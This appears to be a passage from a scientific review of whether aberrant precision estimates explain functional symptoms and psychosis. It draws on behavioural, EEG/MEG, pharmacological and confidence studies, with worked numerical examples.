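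However, *Virtual reality in functional neurological disorder* describes evidence that patients with functional movement disorders favour their own predictions and process new sensory information poorly. This is consistent with strong expectations, but not with sensory input having an unusually large influence. Patients with schizophrenia also show reduced sensory attenuation, so reduced attenuation cannot by itself explain why one person develops a tremor and another a delusion.

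Patients may also be slow to notice their own intentions. In one experiment, healthy people reported an intention to move well before the movement itself, while patients with functional tremor reported the two as simultaneous. The International Parkinson and Movement Disorder Society's *Neurophysiology of functional movement disorders* describes a later study by Baek and colleagues that also found delayed awareness of intention. Someone who notices an intention only as the movement begins might well feel that the movement was involuntary. But neither study measured precision.

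### Predicting one's own head and eye movements

When people turn to look at something far to one side, their eyes arrive before their head. As the head continues to turn, the eyes rotate back to stay on the target. The person planned this movement, so the brain can predict it. Once the head arrives, it wobbles slightly, and the brain has to correct for the wobble using signals from the balance organs.

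In *Unstable Gaze in Functional Dizziness*, Schröder, von Werder and colleagues (2021) used this difference to separate faulty predictions from faulty senses. Eight patients with functional dizziness and 11 healthy people turned towards lights that flashed in a dark room. The researchers measured how much of the head's movement the eyes cancelled out, with 1 meaning perfect compensation.

| Phase | Healthy people | Patients | Healthy people, weighted helmet | Patients, weighted helmet |
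|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head still turning as planned | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Head wobbling after arrival | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

For turns to the left, if the head were still turning at 30 degrees per second, gaze would drift by about 1 degree per second in the healthy group and 5 in the patients. The patients did worse than the healthy group only when they could use a prediction. A helmet that made the head harder to turn reduced compensation by about the same amount in both groups, so the patients' difficulty was not simply a failure to cope with change.

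The brain therefore seems to predict the head's movement incorrectly in functional dizziness. Regnath, Biersack and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Not a general, symptom-unspecific, transdiagnostic marker for functional symptoms* that such predictions may be both wrong and too strong, but the experiment by Schröder and colleagues supports only the claim that they are wrong. A brain with a mistaken model of how its head moves could produce the same drift while judging the reliability of every signal correctly. Such a brain ought to learn from the error eventually, though, and too much confidence in the model would explain why it does not.

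Predictions about eye movements seem to be normal in similar patients. When the eyes follow a moving object, the image of the background sweeps across the retina the other way. The brain predicts this sweep and discounts it, so the world appears to stay still. Pomper, Gebert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Chronic Idiopathic Dizziness Reflect an Impairment of Sensory Predictions of Self-Motion?*, measured this prediction in 15 patients with unexplained dizziness and 21 healthy people. Participants followed a dot moving at 12 degrees per second and said which way a briefly shown background was moving. The researchers used these answers to work out how fast the background had to move to look still. If a background moving at 1.2 degrees per second in the dot's direction looked still, for example, the brain must have predicted 90% of the sweep.

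The patients' predictions were as accurate as the healthy group's. The patients also adapted equally well when the researchers added many trials with a moving background, and the severity of their dizziness was unrelated to their predictions. These results are evidence against a general fault in predicting the effects of one's own movements. They do not contradict Schröder and colleagues' results, because Pomper and colleagues kept the head still, and a patient could have a faulty model of the head even if their model of the eyes is accurate.

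Other researchers asked whether unstable head movements also occur in functional disorders without dizziness. As Regnath and colleagues describe it, *Altered sensorimotor processing in irritable bowel syndrome* found that patients with this condition held their heads less steadily than healthy people, but only while wearing the weighted helmet. Regnath and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 13 patients with chronic pain and 15 healthy people. The two groups were equally steady, and the data were 3.7 times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one. Ten of the 13 patients had a diagnosis that allows for a physical contribution to the pain, so the experiment did not test functional pain alone.

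This null result is only weak evidence against the account by Edwards and colleagues, which places the faulty expectation in the system that produces the symptom. A patient with pain should have a faulty expectation about pain but may have an accurate model of the head. The unsteady head movements of patients with irritable bowel syndrome are harder for the account to explain, because an expectation about the bowels should not affect how steady someone's head is in a helmet.

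Experiments on breathlessness study the symptom itself. Regnath and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers secretly varied how much carbon dioxide people inhaled. Patients with functional breathlessness reported stronger and longer-lasting breathlessness than their carbon dioxide levels would predict. The mismatch was greatest when they strongly expected to be breathless and the signals from the body were weak. A later experiment found something similar in people with fibromyalgia or chronic fatigue syndrome, whose main symptom is not breathlessness. Both results fit the idea that expectations outweigh signals from the body, though the patients' signals might instead have been noisier.

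### Tapping along with the heart

Smith, Kuplicki and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian computational model reveals a failure to adapt interoceptive precision estimates*, tried to estimate the precision people give to signals from the heart. Their patients had depression, anxiety, eating disorders or substance use disorders, not functional disorders, so the study is only indirect evidence about functional symptoms.

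Participants pressed a key whenever they felt a heartbeat, for a minute at a time. In one condition they could guess, and in another they pressed only if they had felt a beat. In a third they also held their breath, which should make the heartbeat easier to feel. After excluding 19 people who had secretly taken their pulse, and others with poor recordings or unusual results on a control task, the researchers had data from 52 healthy people and 382 patients.

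The model divides the time around each heartbeat into a period just after the beat and a period before the next one. It then estimates how strongly the person expects a heartbeat and how closely the taps follow the heart. The second number, the precision estimate, runs from 0, when taps are unrelated to the heart, to 0.5, when they follow it perfectly.

In healthy people, the average precision rose from 0.04 to 0.07 when they held their breath. None of the patient groups showed a significant rise, and their averages during the breath-hold were 0.03 or 0.04. A model with a difference between healthy people and patients fitted the data about 140 times better than one without it. The researchers found no strong evidence that the groups differed in how much they expected a heartbeat.

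The difference in behaviour is small. With a typical expectation of 0.18, someone with a precision of 0.07 taps in about 23% of the periods just after a beat and 14% of the other periods. With a precision of 0.04, the figures are 20% and 16%. When participants tapped along with a tone instead, average precision was between 0.12 and 0.21.

Lavalley, Hakimi and colleagues, from the same institute, reported the same failure in a replication, *Transdiagnostic failure to adapt interoceptive precision estimates* (2024). An analysis of tap timing in *Perceptual insensitivity to the modulation of interoceptive signals* also points to a blunted response in patients.

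The patients may underestimate how reliable their heartbeat signals are, or, as Smith and colleagues concede, the signals may really be noisier and the low estimates correct. Their model cannot distinguish these possibilities because it takes the heartbeats directly from an electrical recording of the heart and assumes that they reach the brain without error. Any noise on the way would therefore appear in the results as a low precision estimate. Unsteady tapping would have the same effect, although the researchers adjusted for it using the tone task.

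The participants' own ratings weaken the case for a wrong precision estimate. Like healthy people, patients generally felt their heartbeat more intensely and were more confident in their tapping when they held their breath. Patients with both depression and anxiety rated their confidence at 52 out of 100, compared with 48 in the healthy group, a difference that may be due to chance. If their brains had treated the heartbeat as unreliable, they should have been less confident. A single rating per condition is a crude measure, but the ratings fit noisy signals or noisy responses at least as well as they fit a low precision estimate.

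Researchers can also learn little about individual patients from the task. A person's precision in one condition barely predicted their precision in another, and no link between precision and symptom severity remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Lao-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that people with anxiety may assign too much precision to bodily signs of threat, whereas the anxious patients here seemed to assign too little to their heartbeat. Both could be true, since people who cannot tell exactly when their heart beats can still be frightened when it races.

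Other heartbeat tasks have worse problems. Smith and colleagues found that when people were told not to guess, their accuracy at counting heartbeats mainly reflected how strongly they expected to feel them. Billaux, Desmedt and colleagues (2025), in *Validity Concerns About the Heartbeat Counting Task Extend to Alcohol Use disorder*, tested 48 patients and 41 healthy people and also questioned the validity of a version in which participants count only the beats they feel. Older reports that patients count their heartbeats badly are therefore weak evidence about bodily precision.

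### Errors about a leg and errors about its signals

Someone with functional weakness may believe that a leg cannot bear weight when it can. A doctor who examined the patient carelessly could make the same error about the leg. But only the patient's brain receives signals from inside the leg, so only it can misjudge how reliable those signals are for its own perception.

The two errors can produce the same symptom. In the earlier example, a leg with a strength of 10 seemed to have a strength of 3.6 because an expectation with a precision of 4 outweighed signals with a precision of 1. If the signals really had a precision of 1, the patient judged their precision correctly but was too sure of a false expectation about the leg. Another patient might hold the same expectation with a precision of only 1 but take the signals to have a precision of 0.25. The leg would again seem to have a strength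 of 3.6, but this patient would also be underestimating the precision of the signals.

Edwards and colleagues mainly describe the first patient. They attribute the excess precision to an expectation about the body, so the short argument that aberrant precision implies an error about one's own signals does not apply directly. It is also unclear whether an error about one's own body is enough for a self-representation, since people can be wrong about their legs in much the same way as they can be wrong about their cars.

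The mistake about agency seems closer to an error about oneself, because a patient who thinks a tremor merely happened to them has misunderstood their own part in producing it. But this mistake is not itself a wrong precision estimate. It arises because the higher levels of the brain did not predict the movement, which could happen for many reasons besides wrong precision.

Functional cognitive disorder, in which people are troubled by memory problems that tests do not confirm, may be a clearer case of misjudging one's own reliability. *Functional Cognitive Disorders (FCD)* describes a proposal by Bhome and colleagues to extend the account by Edwards and colleagues to this condition. In this version, the false expectation is about the person's own cognitive ability. Researchers could test this by asking people how many answers they expect to get right. Someone who expects to remember 60%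 of a list but remembers 90% has underestimated their memory.

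## Brain recordings and drug studies

Behavioural experiments often reveal only the ratio of two precisions, so researchers have also looked for the precision estimate in the brain. Most have studied gain, the ratio of a neuron's output to its input.

### How gain could set the weight of an error

Shaw, Sumner and Berndt (2026), in *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry*, describe the usual proposal, in which pyramidal cells (the main excitatory neurons of the cortex) in the upper layers send prediction errors to higher brain areas, and those in the deeper layers send predictions back down. The higher the gain of an upper-layer cell, the more its error signal affects the areas above. This gain depends on NMDA receptors, which respond to the transmitter glutamate, and on interneurons, which inhibit nearby cells. Neuromodulators such as dopamine can change the gain across large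 parts of the brain.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a precision of 1, the input is 10, and the cells that signal sensory errors multiply them by 4. The brain's estimate moves until the pull towards the input equals the pull towards the prior. This happens at 8, where the sensory error of 2 is multiplied by 4 to produce a pull of 8, and the distance of 8 from the prior produces an equal pull back. If the cells multiply errors by 0.25 instead, the estimate settles at 2. Bayes' rule gave the same answers in the earlier examples, so a network could weight its errors correctly without calculating a ratio.

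If the gain is the precision estimate, a wrong gain is a wrong estimate. But the estimate might be encoded elsewhere, for example in the activity of dopamine-releasing cells, and the gain might only apply it. A faulty receptor could then make the gain wrong even though the estimate is right. And if a person's signals really are noisy, a low gain is correct.

### The response to an unexpected tone

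Much of the evidence comes from a brain response called mismatch negativity. Researchers play a series of identical tones, occasionally insert one with a different length or pitch, and record electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) or the magnetic fields it produces (MEG). Between about 100 and 250 milliseconds after the odd tone, the electrical response is more negative than after an ordinary one, and this difference is the mismatch negativity. It appears even if the person is watching a silent film.

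Convertino, Olszak and colleagues (2026) combined 140 studies in *Mismatch Negativity in Schizophrenia* and found that mismatch negativity was 0.72 standard deviations smaller in patients. The reduction was 0.37 in people at high risk, 0.50 in a first episode of psychosis and 0.85 in chronic schizophrenia. It varied with how long patients had been ill and with their dose of antipsychotics, but not with the severity of their symptoms.

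Mancini and Nour (2025), in *If Mismatch Negativity Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, discuss an experiment by Erickson and colleagues with 56 patients with schizophrenia, 48 healthy people and 34 people who often heard voices but functioned well. The patients had reduced mismatch negativity both to tones of the wrong length and to breaks in a pattern of tones. The voice hearers without an illness did not, although their voices were about as severe. This is a problem for the idea that the reduction reflects whatever causes hallucinations. In the study by Powers and colleagues, similar voice hearers did give their expectations too much weight relative to sound, so mismatch negativity may not detect the abnormality that matters for hallucinations. Mancini and Nour suggest that tones may be too simple to engage the beliefs involved in psychosis.

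Researchers also disagree about what the response measures. Lieder, Daunizeau and colleagues (2013) put five major theories into mathematical form to test them against EEG data in *Modelling Trial-by-Trial Changes in the Mismatch Negativity*. On one older view, the response requires no prediction, because the neurons that respond to the ordinary tone become less responsive with repetition, while those that respond to the odd tone remain responsive.

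Even if the response reflects prediction error, its size depends on the error and the gain. A gain of 2 with an error of 10 gives the same response as a gain of 4 with an error of 5. Patients could therefore have a small response because their gain is low or because, like the altered birdsong agent, they never firmly expected the ordinary tone. Adams, Pinotsis and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Modeling of Electroencephalography and Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Paradigms*, found some support for weak expectations. About 175 milliseconds after an ordinary tone, their patients showed an exaggerated response that looked like a reaction to an odd tone.

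A third possibility is that patients' responses are noisier. Kholghi and Northoff (2026), in *Schizophrenia*, analysed MEG recordings from 25 patients in a first episode and 24 healthy people. They measured how consistent the timing of brain rhythms was from one tone to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. For tones of the wrong length, the average was 0.10 in patients and 0.16 in healthy people. The mismatch response to these tones was 35% smaller in patients, and in both groups people with less consistent timing had smaller responses.

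Inconsistent timing would shrink the average response even if each response were full-sized, because the peaks would no longer coincide. If the brain's signals are this unreliable in schizophrenia, a low precision estimate would be correct. However, a weak response has less effect on the timing of the brain's other activity, so low gain could make the timing look inconsistent. Nearly all the patients were taking antipsychotics, though their dose was not clearly related to any of the measures.

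### Estimating gain with a model

Researchers use dynamic causal modelling to estimate gain from scalp recordings, because they cannot measure it directly. They build a model of several connected brain areas, each with excitatory and inhibitory cells, and calculate the recording it would produce. They then adjust the strengths of the connections until the model's output matches the real recording. One of these strengths is the self-inhibition of upper-layer pyramidal cells, which lowers gain as it increases.

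Adams, Pinotsis and colleagues applied this method to more than 100 patients with schizophrenia, a similar number of healthy people and 57 relatives of patients. They used EEG recorded at rest, in response to odd tones and in response to clicks repeated 40 times a second, as well as brain scans at rest. For the resting EEG, they tried five plausible changes to a simulated circuit, and only greater self-inhibition reproduced all three differences in the patients' brain rhythms. The other recordings also suggested lower gain in patients, although for the clicks the evidence came from a comparison with relatives.

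Among the patients, however, those who heard things abnormally tended to have less inhibition in auditory areas or a nearby speech area. Adams and colleagues suggest that the illness first lowers the gain of pyramidal cells, that the brain compensates by reducing inhibition, and that this compensation produces the symptoms. This explanation fits poorly with the birdsong simulation, in which the agent hallucinated only after its sensory precision had fallen. It also means that a patient's gain could be abnormally low, abnormally high or back to normal, depending on how far the compensation has gone.

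An earlier study, *Impaired prefrontal synaptic gain in people with psychosis and their relatives* (Ranlund, Adams and colleagues, 2015), found higher gain. It modelled the responses of 24 patients, 25 relatives and 35 healthy people to odd tones. Cells in the patients' right frontal cortex were more excitable than normal overall, but became less excitable after an odd tone instead of more. The later study deserves more weight because it is larger and used several kinds of recording. If a single fault explained the results from all the recordings, patients with low gain in one should also have low gain in the others, but the later study found only weak evidence of this.

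The modelled gain can also change for reasons unrelated to precision. *A canonical microcircuit for estimating Excitation/Inhibition (E/I) balance* lists NMDA receptor function, neuromodulators and synapse loss as possible causes of reduced excitability in pyramidal cells. *Alzheimer's disease and its progression reduce pyramidal cell gain and connectivity* reports lower gain and a smaller mismatch negativity in Alzheimer's disease. Synapse loss may weaken all of the brain's responses without changing its estimates of how reliable its signals are.

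These models are therefore little help in choosing among the three possible faults, because they estimate the gain a circuit applies but not the gain that would be right for that person's signals.

### Ketamine as a model of early psychosis

Researchers can use a drug to change gain and observe the effects. Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors and temporarily produces some of the symptoms of psychosis in healthy people. It also usually reduces mismatch negativity. *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Effects on Speech-Related Mismatch Negativity* found this reduction for speech sounds and notes that meta-analyses of studies using simple tones found it too. But the effect may depend on the drug and the dose. In *The effect of NMDA-R antagonist, MK-801, on neuronal mismatch*, a low dose of another NMDA blocker increased the response in anaesthetised rats.

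In *Selective Prefrontal Disinhibition in a Roving Auditory Oddball Paradigm* (2019), Rosch, Auksztulewicz and colleagues gave 18 healthy men ketamine in one session and a placebo in another. Some of the first participants felt sick or disoriented, so the researchers cut the dose by two thirds, and 12 of the 18 received the lower dose. Participants heard a tone between 2 and 36 times before its pitch changed. Ketamine reduced the response to the pitch change, but the difference in its peak was not statistically significant.

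The researchers used dynamic causal modelling to test whether ketamine alters the circuits in the same way whatever the person hears, or interferes with how they adjust as a tone becomes familiar. The first explanation fitted the data better. Ketamine reduced inhibition in the frontal cortex and increased it in parts of the temporal cortex, for new and familiar tones alike. The frontal change resembles the one that Ranlund and colleagues found in patients and is the opposite of the later finding by Adams and colleagues. The stage of illness cannot easily explain this difference. Ketamine may imitate an early stage better than a chronic one, but Ranlund and colleagues' patients had been ill for an average of 12 years.

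Weber, Diaconescu and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Prediction Errors During Auditory Mismatch Under Pharmacological Manipulations*, reanalysed recordings from 19 people who had received ketamine and a placebo, calculating a prediction error for every tone. Ketamine weakened the brain's response to errors about how likely one tone was to follow another. This suggests that ketamine disrupts learning about patterns, while the model by Rosch and colleagues suggests a constant change in excitability. Both could be true, since a circuit with the wrong excitability may also learn badly.

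Ketamine changes gain by blocking a receptor, without giving the brain evidence that the tones have become less reliable. The change is therefore unlikely to be an accurate response to noisier input, unless the drug also makes the brain's own signals noisier. It could reflect a wrong estimate of precision or a failure to apply a correct one. Patients may have neither fault, because their gain may have changed for another reason.

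### Dopamine and the reliability of rewards

In *Precision weighting of cortical unsigned prediction error signals benefits learning* (Haarsma, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), participants predicted the size of a reward and then saw the actual reward. The rewards varied around a fixed average, which participants had to work out to do well. The standard deviation was 5, 10 or 15, and a cue showed participants in advance which to expect, so they knew how reliable the feedback would be.

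A prediction error of 10 is two standard deviations when the standard deviation is 5, but two thirds of a standard deviation when it is 15. Activity in the upper frontal cortex followed this pattern, with a larger response to errors of the same size when the rewards were more reliable, whether the reward was better or worse than predicted. People whose responses differed more between reliable and unreliable rewards also tended to make more accurate predictions, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.45.

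Of 59 healthy volunteers, 20 took a placebo before the scan, 20 took sulpiride, which blocks a type of dopamine receptor, and 19 took bromocriptine, which stimulates dopamine receptors. With sulpiride, the response in the left frontal cortex varied less with reliability, and predictions were less accurate overall. The effect on the right side was not significant, and bromocriptine had no clear effect on how the response varied with reliability.

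Sulpiride probably did not make people forget a cue they had just seen, so they may have had the right estimate while the drug kept it from affecting the frontal response. But the frontal cortex may use a different estimate from the one a person could report, and the drug might have distorted the estimate the frontal cortex uses.

In a second experiment, Haarsma and colleagues tested 20 people in a first episode of psychosis, 24 at high risk and 30 healthy people, using rewards with standard deviations of 5 and 15. The healthy and high-risk groups made better predictions when the rewards were more reliable, but the first-episode group did not. Reliability also affected the first-episode group's right frontal response less. This effect appeared in only nine voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain, and the groups did not differ on the left, where sulpiride had acted. The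 researchers did not measure the patients' dopamine, and the best-established dopamine abnormality in psychosis is in the striatum, deep in the brain, rather than in the cortex.

The rewards were equally variable for everyone, so the patients could have had noisier signals only if the noise came from the patients themselves. Suppose lapses of attention added a variance of 200 to every reward they saw. The variance of the more reliable rewards would rise from 25 to 225, and that of the less reliable ones from 225 to 425. The more reliable rewards would then be less than twice as precise as the others, instead of nine times, and the patients would be right to treat them more alike. But that is a lot of noise for a reward shown on a screen, so a wrong or misapplied precision estimate seems more likely. Telling a wrong estimate from a misapplied one would again require something like confidence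 reports.

The healthy and high-risk groups also learned faster from reliable rewards, but the first-episode group did not. This difference is weaker evidence of a fault, because reliability should affect the speed of learning only if the person started with some expectation of the average. Someone with no expectation should take the mean of all the rewards so far, which gives the tenth reward a weight of one tenth however much the rewards vary.

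### Precision signals when the statistics change

In *Localizing hierarchical prediction errors and precisions during an oddball task with volatility*, Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2025) looked for precision signals by playing 1,800 high and low tones to 43 healthy people who were busy with a visual task. In stable phases, the probability of each tone stayed the same for at least 90 tones, and in volatile phases it changed more often. Mismatch negativity was larger in the stable phases, where an odd tone is more surprising.

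The participants did not respond to the tones, so the researchers could not estimate what each person believed. Instead, they used the hierarchical Gaussian filter to calculate what an ideal learner would believe after each tone, and searched for brain activity that varied with these values. Activity 117 milliseconds after a tone varied with the model's weight on errors about the tones, and activity at 207 milliseconds varied with its weight on errors about volatility. The prediction errors themselves had their strongest effects at 137 and 141 milliseconds.

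The timing of these signals is clearer than their location. Charlton and colleagues trace the later weight to the left primary auditory cortex in their results, but to the right superior temporal gyrus in their discussion.

The experiment suggests that the healthy brain adjusts something like a learning rate as the world changes. It cannot show whether anyone's estimate was wrong, because the model assigned essentially the same values to every participant. These values were also ratios of precisions, so brain activity that correlated with them does not show which precision changed. Charlton and colleagues recommend having participants respond to the tones, so that researchers can compare each person's own beliefs with their brain activity.

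### When gain would carry information about reliability

Most recordings from patients cannot distinguish a brain that lowers its gain because a signal is unreliable from one whose gain is lower for another reason. Similarly, a hearing aid can become quieter because its battery is weak, or because it measures the background noise and turns down a microphone that picks up too much of it. Only the second kind of quieting depends on how reliable the signal is.

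Gain could also follow reliability without the brain using gain as an estimate of reliability. Many neurons adjust to the range of inputs they receive and respond more steeply when that range is narrow, which leaves less of their response range unused. Reliable rewards have a narrow range, so the frontal response that Haarsma and colleagues measured might be an adjustment of this kind.

To show that some brain activity represents reliability, researchers would need to vary reliability in several ways, such as by blurring a picture, showing it only briefly or covering it with random dots. The same activity should track reliability in every case, even though the pictures look different. The rest of the brain should also use this activity as information about reliability, so that it affects how far a person revises a belief, how much they rely on another sense and whether they look again. If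 researchers changed only this activity, all three should shift as though the picture had become clearer or less clear. Confidence reports would be a less direct test, because Shaw and colleagues distinguish the precision of a prediction error from a person's confidence in their own decisions.

The sulpiride experiment comes closest to meeting these requirements. Frontal activity adjusted to the reliability that the cue indicated, people whose activity adjusted more strongly made better predictions, and sulpiride reduced both the adjustment and the accuracy of the predictions. But the researchers varied reliability in only one way, and sulpiride acts on dopamine receptors throughout the brain, so it could have made the predictions worse through some other effect.

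## Experiments that measure actual noise and estimated noise separately

To show that a precision estimate is wrong, an experimenter must measure both how reliable a person's signals are and how reliable the person takes them to be. Most of the clinical experiments measured only one of these, or a ratio that depends on both. Researchers who study confidence in healthy people often measure both, and have found that healthy people misjudge their own noise too.

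### Getting both numbers from one task

Suppose someone repeatedly judges whether a line tilts left or right of vertical. The line always tilts by 1 degree, and both directions are equally likely. Because of noise in the visual system, the sensed tilt varies around the true one. The best strategy is to answer "right" whenever the sensed tilt is to the right, however noisy the signal is. Accuracy therefore depends on the actual noise and not on the person's estimate of it. Someone whose noise has a variance of 1 is correct 84% of the time, and someone whose noise has a variance of 4 is correct 69% of the time. An experimenter can therefore calculate the noise from accuracy.

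Confidence also depends on the estimated variance. If the actual variance is 4, a sensed tilt of 2 degrees should make the person 73% sure. Someone who believes the variance is 1 will be 98% sure of the same answer. The figures below are averages over many trials.

| Case | Actual precision | Precision estimate | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear signals, accurate estimate | 1 | 1 | 84% | 84% |
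| Noisy signals, accurate estimate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 69% | 69% |
| Noisy signals, estimate too high | 0.25 | 1 | 69% | 88% |
| Clear signals, estimate too low | 1 | 0.25 | 84% | 64% |

These figures depend on people reporting their confidence as an honest probability. Two equally confident people may describe themselves as "very sure" and "fairly sure", so some researchers pay people for accurate ratings or ask them to bet on their answers.

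Another way to find the estimate is to measure how much weight people give each of two senses when they combine them. But like the weight on a prediction error, this weight depends only on a ratio of precisions, so it would stay the same if the person overestimated the precision of both senses fourfold.

Brain recordings can be a second way to measure the actual noise. Van Bergen and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how precisely activity in a person's visual cortex specified the tilt of a pattern. When the activity was less precise, people's answers were more variable. But noisy signals make answers more variable whether or not the person knows about the noise, so this method does not measure the person's own estimate of the noise.

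### Misjudging scattered lines

In *Variance misperception explains illusions of confidence in simple perceptual decisions* (Zylberberg, Roelfsema and Sigman, 2014), six people saw 60 short lines for 0.3 seconds on each trial. They reported whether the lines tilted left or right on average, and whether their confidence was high or low. The lines were nearly parallel on some trials and varied widely in tilt on others. Each person completed 1,800 trials, and the researchers adjusted the average tilt to keep accuracy at about 67% for each level of variation.

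The participants' accuracy implied noise with a standard deviation of 2.6 degrees for the least scattered lines, 4.1 for the intermediate ones and 6.3 for the most scattered. The participants should therefore have needed a larger sensed tilt to feel confident about scattered lines. Instead, they tended to be more confident when the lines were more scattered.

This can happen because noise makes large sensed tilts more common. Suppose the lines have no average tilt, and someone feels confident whenever they sense a tilt of more than 5 degrees. They will feel confident on about 5% of trials with the least scattered lines and 43% with the most scattered.

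To find out how far people adjusted for the scatter, Zylberberg and colleagues fitted this equation to their confidence:

assumed noise = w × actual noise + (1 − w) × average noise

The value of w is 1 if a person adjusts fully to the noise on each trial and 0 if they don't adjust at all. The fitted values ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.74. For the least scattered lines, someone with the mean value would assume a standard deviation of 3.0 degrees instead of the actual 2.6, so their precision estimate would be 28% too low. For the most scattered lines, they would assume 5.8 degrees instead of 6.3, so their precision estimate would be 18% too high.

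The participants might have been careless with their ratings, so the researchers tested 25 more people, who rated their confidence on a continuous scale. The scoring rule awarded the most points, on average, when stated confidence matched accuracy. Someone who was right 67% of the time would average 15 points per trial by reporting 67%, but only about 8.5 by reporting 90%. These participants were still more confident about scattered lines, though the effect was smaller.

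The value of w shows how well people adjust their estimate when the noise changes, but not whether the estimate is right overall. Someone who underestimated their noise by the same factor at every level of scatter could still have a w of 1, because the researchers set the model's threshold for "high" confidence to match how often people reported high confidence. This is an important limitation for testing the clinical theories, because many of them propose a persistent error.

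Rahnev, in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, reviews more than 50 studies in which differences in confidence did not match differences in accuracy. He thinks the most promising explanation for most of them is that people adjust too little for changes in noise. Exceptions include experiments in which people judged the average colour of a set of patches and were less confident when the colours varied more.

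In some of the studies that Rahnev describes, researchers altered brain activity while keeping the picture the same. Magnetic pulses to the visual cortex made people less accurate but more confident, and electrical stimulation of motion-sensitive areas had a similar effect in monkeys. The researchers attribute both results to noise that the stimulation added to the visual signals. If they are right, a brain can fail to register that its processing has become noisier.

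### Confidence at the edge of vision

Vision becomes less precise away from the point where a person is looking, yet people rarely notice how poor their peripheral vision is. One explanation is that they overestimate its precision.

Odegaard and colleagues found some support for this. People were more confident in their wrong answers about a striped patch in the periphery when other patterns surrounded it than when it appeared alone. But *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) points out that this experiment did not compare the periphery with the centre.

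*Underconfidence in peripheral vision* (Toscani, Mamassian and Valsecchi, 2021) made that comparison with 15 people. On each trial, participants judged the tilt of one striped patch at the centre of their gaze and another 30 degrees to the right. They then chose the judgement they thought was more likely to be correct, which avoided differences in how people use a rating scale. The researchers varied the contrast of the patches to find out how accurate each judgement had to be for people to trust the two equally.

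Peripheral judgements had to be better by about 2 standard deviations, which is the difference between guessing and being right 98% of the time. People were therefore strongly underconfident in their peripheral vision. Another experiment ruled out the size and contrast of the patches as the reason.

Sharvashidze, Toscani and Valsecchi (2025), in *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task*, used the same method and found the opposite. Twelve people saw photographs for 50 milliseconds, either with only the centre visible or with the centre blanked out, and said whether each showed a beach, desert, forest or mountain. The central judgement had to be better than the peripheral one by about 0.9 standard deviations for people to trust the two equally. That is roughly the difference between being right 50% and 82% of the time.

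People may have trusted the peripheral view because it showed more of the picture. Sharvashidze and colleagues suggest instead that people trust peripheral vision for tasks it usually does well, such as getting the gist of a scene, and distrust it for fine detail. The brain may therefore have a different precision estimate for each kind of task, even when the same part of the eye supplies the signal.

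Other researchers have found that people accurately judge how precise their peripheral vision is. In Li and Landy's (2025) *Visual confidence accurately tracks increased internal noise in peripheral vision*, participants marked where they thought a target had appeared and drew a circle around that point. They could earn a reward if the circle contained the target, but larger circles offered smaller rewards. People's location judgements became less precise further from the centre of vision, and their circles grew to match. An ideal-observer model predicted this well.

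However, that model needed a separate parameter for each person's attitude to risk. A small circle can mean that someone overestimates their precision or that they like taking risks. Like the value of w, the circles are better evidence of how people adjust to changes in noise than of whether their estimates of it are right overall.

### Expectations about one's own noise

One possible reason a healthy brain misjudges its own noise is that it has to estimate noise the way it estimates anything else, by combining current evidence with an expectation from past experience. The evidence might be how scattered the lines look on this trial, and the expectation might be how noisy such signals usually are.

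Zylberberg and colleagues fitted an equation of the same form. On this reading, w is the weight on the current evidence, and the average noise is what the person expects. A 0.3-second glimpse is imperfect evidence of scatter, so moving the estimate towards the average could make it more accurate over many trials. The best precision estimate available to a person could therefore be slightly wrong on almost every trial.

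A patient could misestimate noise because they expect the wrong amount or because they have poor evidence about the current level. Winter and Peters, as summarised by Sharvashidze and colleagues, modelled the first possibility for peripheral vision. Simulated observers were overconfident in the periphery when they had a false expectation about the shape of the noise distribution, but showed no bias in confidence when their expectations about noise were accurate.

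Researchers could separate the two sources of error by changing how often noisy trials occur. If widely scattered lines became rare, people should come to expect less noise and so become more confident about the scattered lines that remain, even though those lines provide the same evidence as before.

### Confidence in schizophrenia

Clinical researchers have mostly studied metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence distinguishes their correct answers from their mistakes. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder* (Hohendorf and Bauer, 2023) combined 12 studies of people with symptoms of psychosis and found that their sensitivity was 0.53 standard deviations lower than healthy people's. Across eight comparisons involving compulsivity, addiction or functional cognitive disorder, the reduction was 0.24 standard deviations and could have been due to chance.

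Such comparisons are fair only if both groups perform the task equally well, because mistakes are easier to recognise when a task is easy. Hohendorf and Bauer therefore excluded studies in which the groups' performance differed significantly, but a small study can easily miss a real difference in performance. An earlier meta-analysis led by Martin Rouy found a similar overall reduction of 0.57 in schizophrenia, but the reduction was much smaller in the studies that had actively matched performance.

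Rouy, Pereira and colleagues then tested 34 patients and 36 healthy people in *Confidence in visual detection, familiarity and recollection judgments is preserved in schizophrenia* (2023). Participants looked for faces hidden in visual noise, said whether they had just seen a face, or recalled the colour of its background. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. The patients made more mistakes in all three tasks, so the researchers used a model of confidence that accounts for differences in performance.

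The study found no deficit in patients' metacognitive sensitivity. A simpler analysis gave positive evidence of no deficit in the two memory tasks but was inconclusive for face detection. Sensitivity was also unrelated to symptoms such as hallucinations and delusions, though most patients had only mild symptoms at the time.

Even a clear deficit would not have shown that patients misjudge their own noise. In the tilted-line example, someone with noisy signals who estimates their precision accurately is 62% sure after sensing a tilt of 1 degree and 73% sure after sensing 2 degrees. Someone with the same signals who overestimates their precision is 88% and 98% sure. Both are more confident after sensing the larger tilt, when they are more likely to be right, so their confidence distinguishes correct answers from mistakes equally well.

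Measures of metacognitive sensitivity are designed to ignore a person's overall level of confidence, but a persistently wrong estimate of noise would appear in that level. Misestimation would lower sensitivity mainly if the noise varied from trial to trial and the person failed to adjust. Sensitivity could also be low because the person's confidence ratings are erratic.

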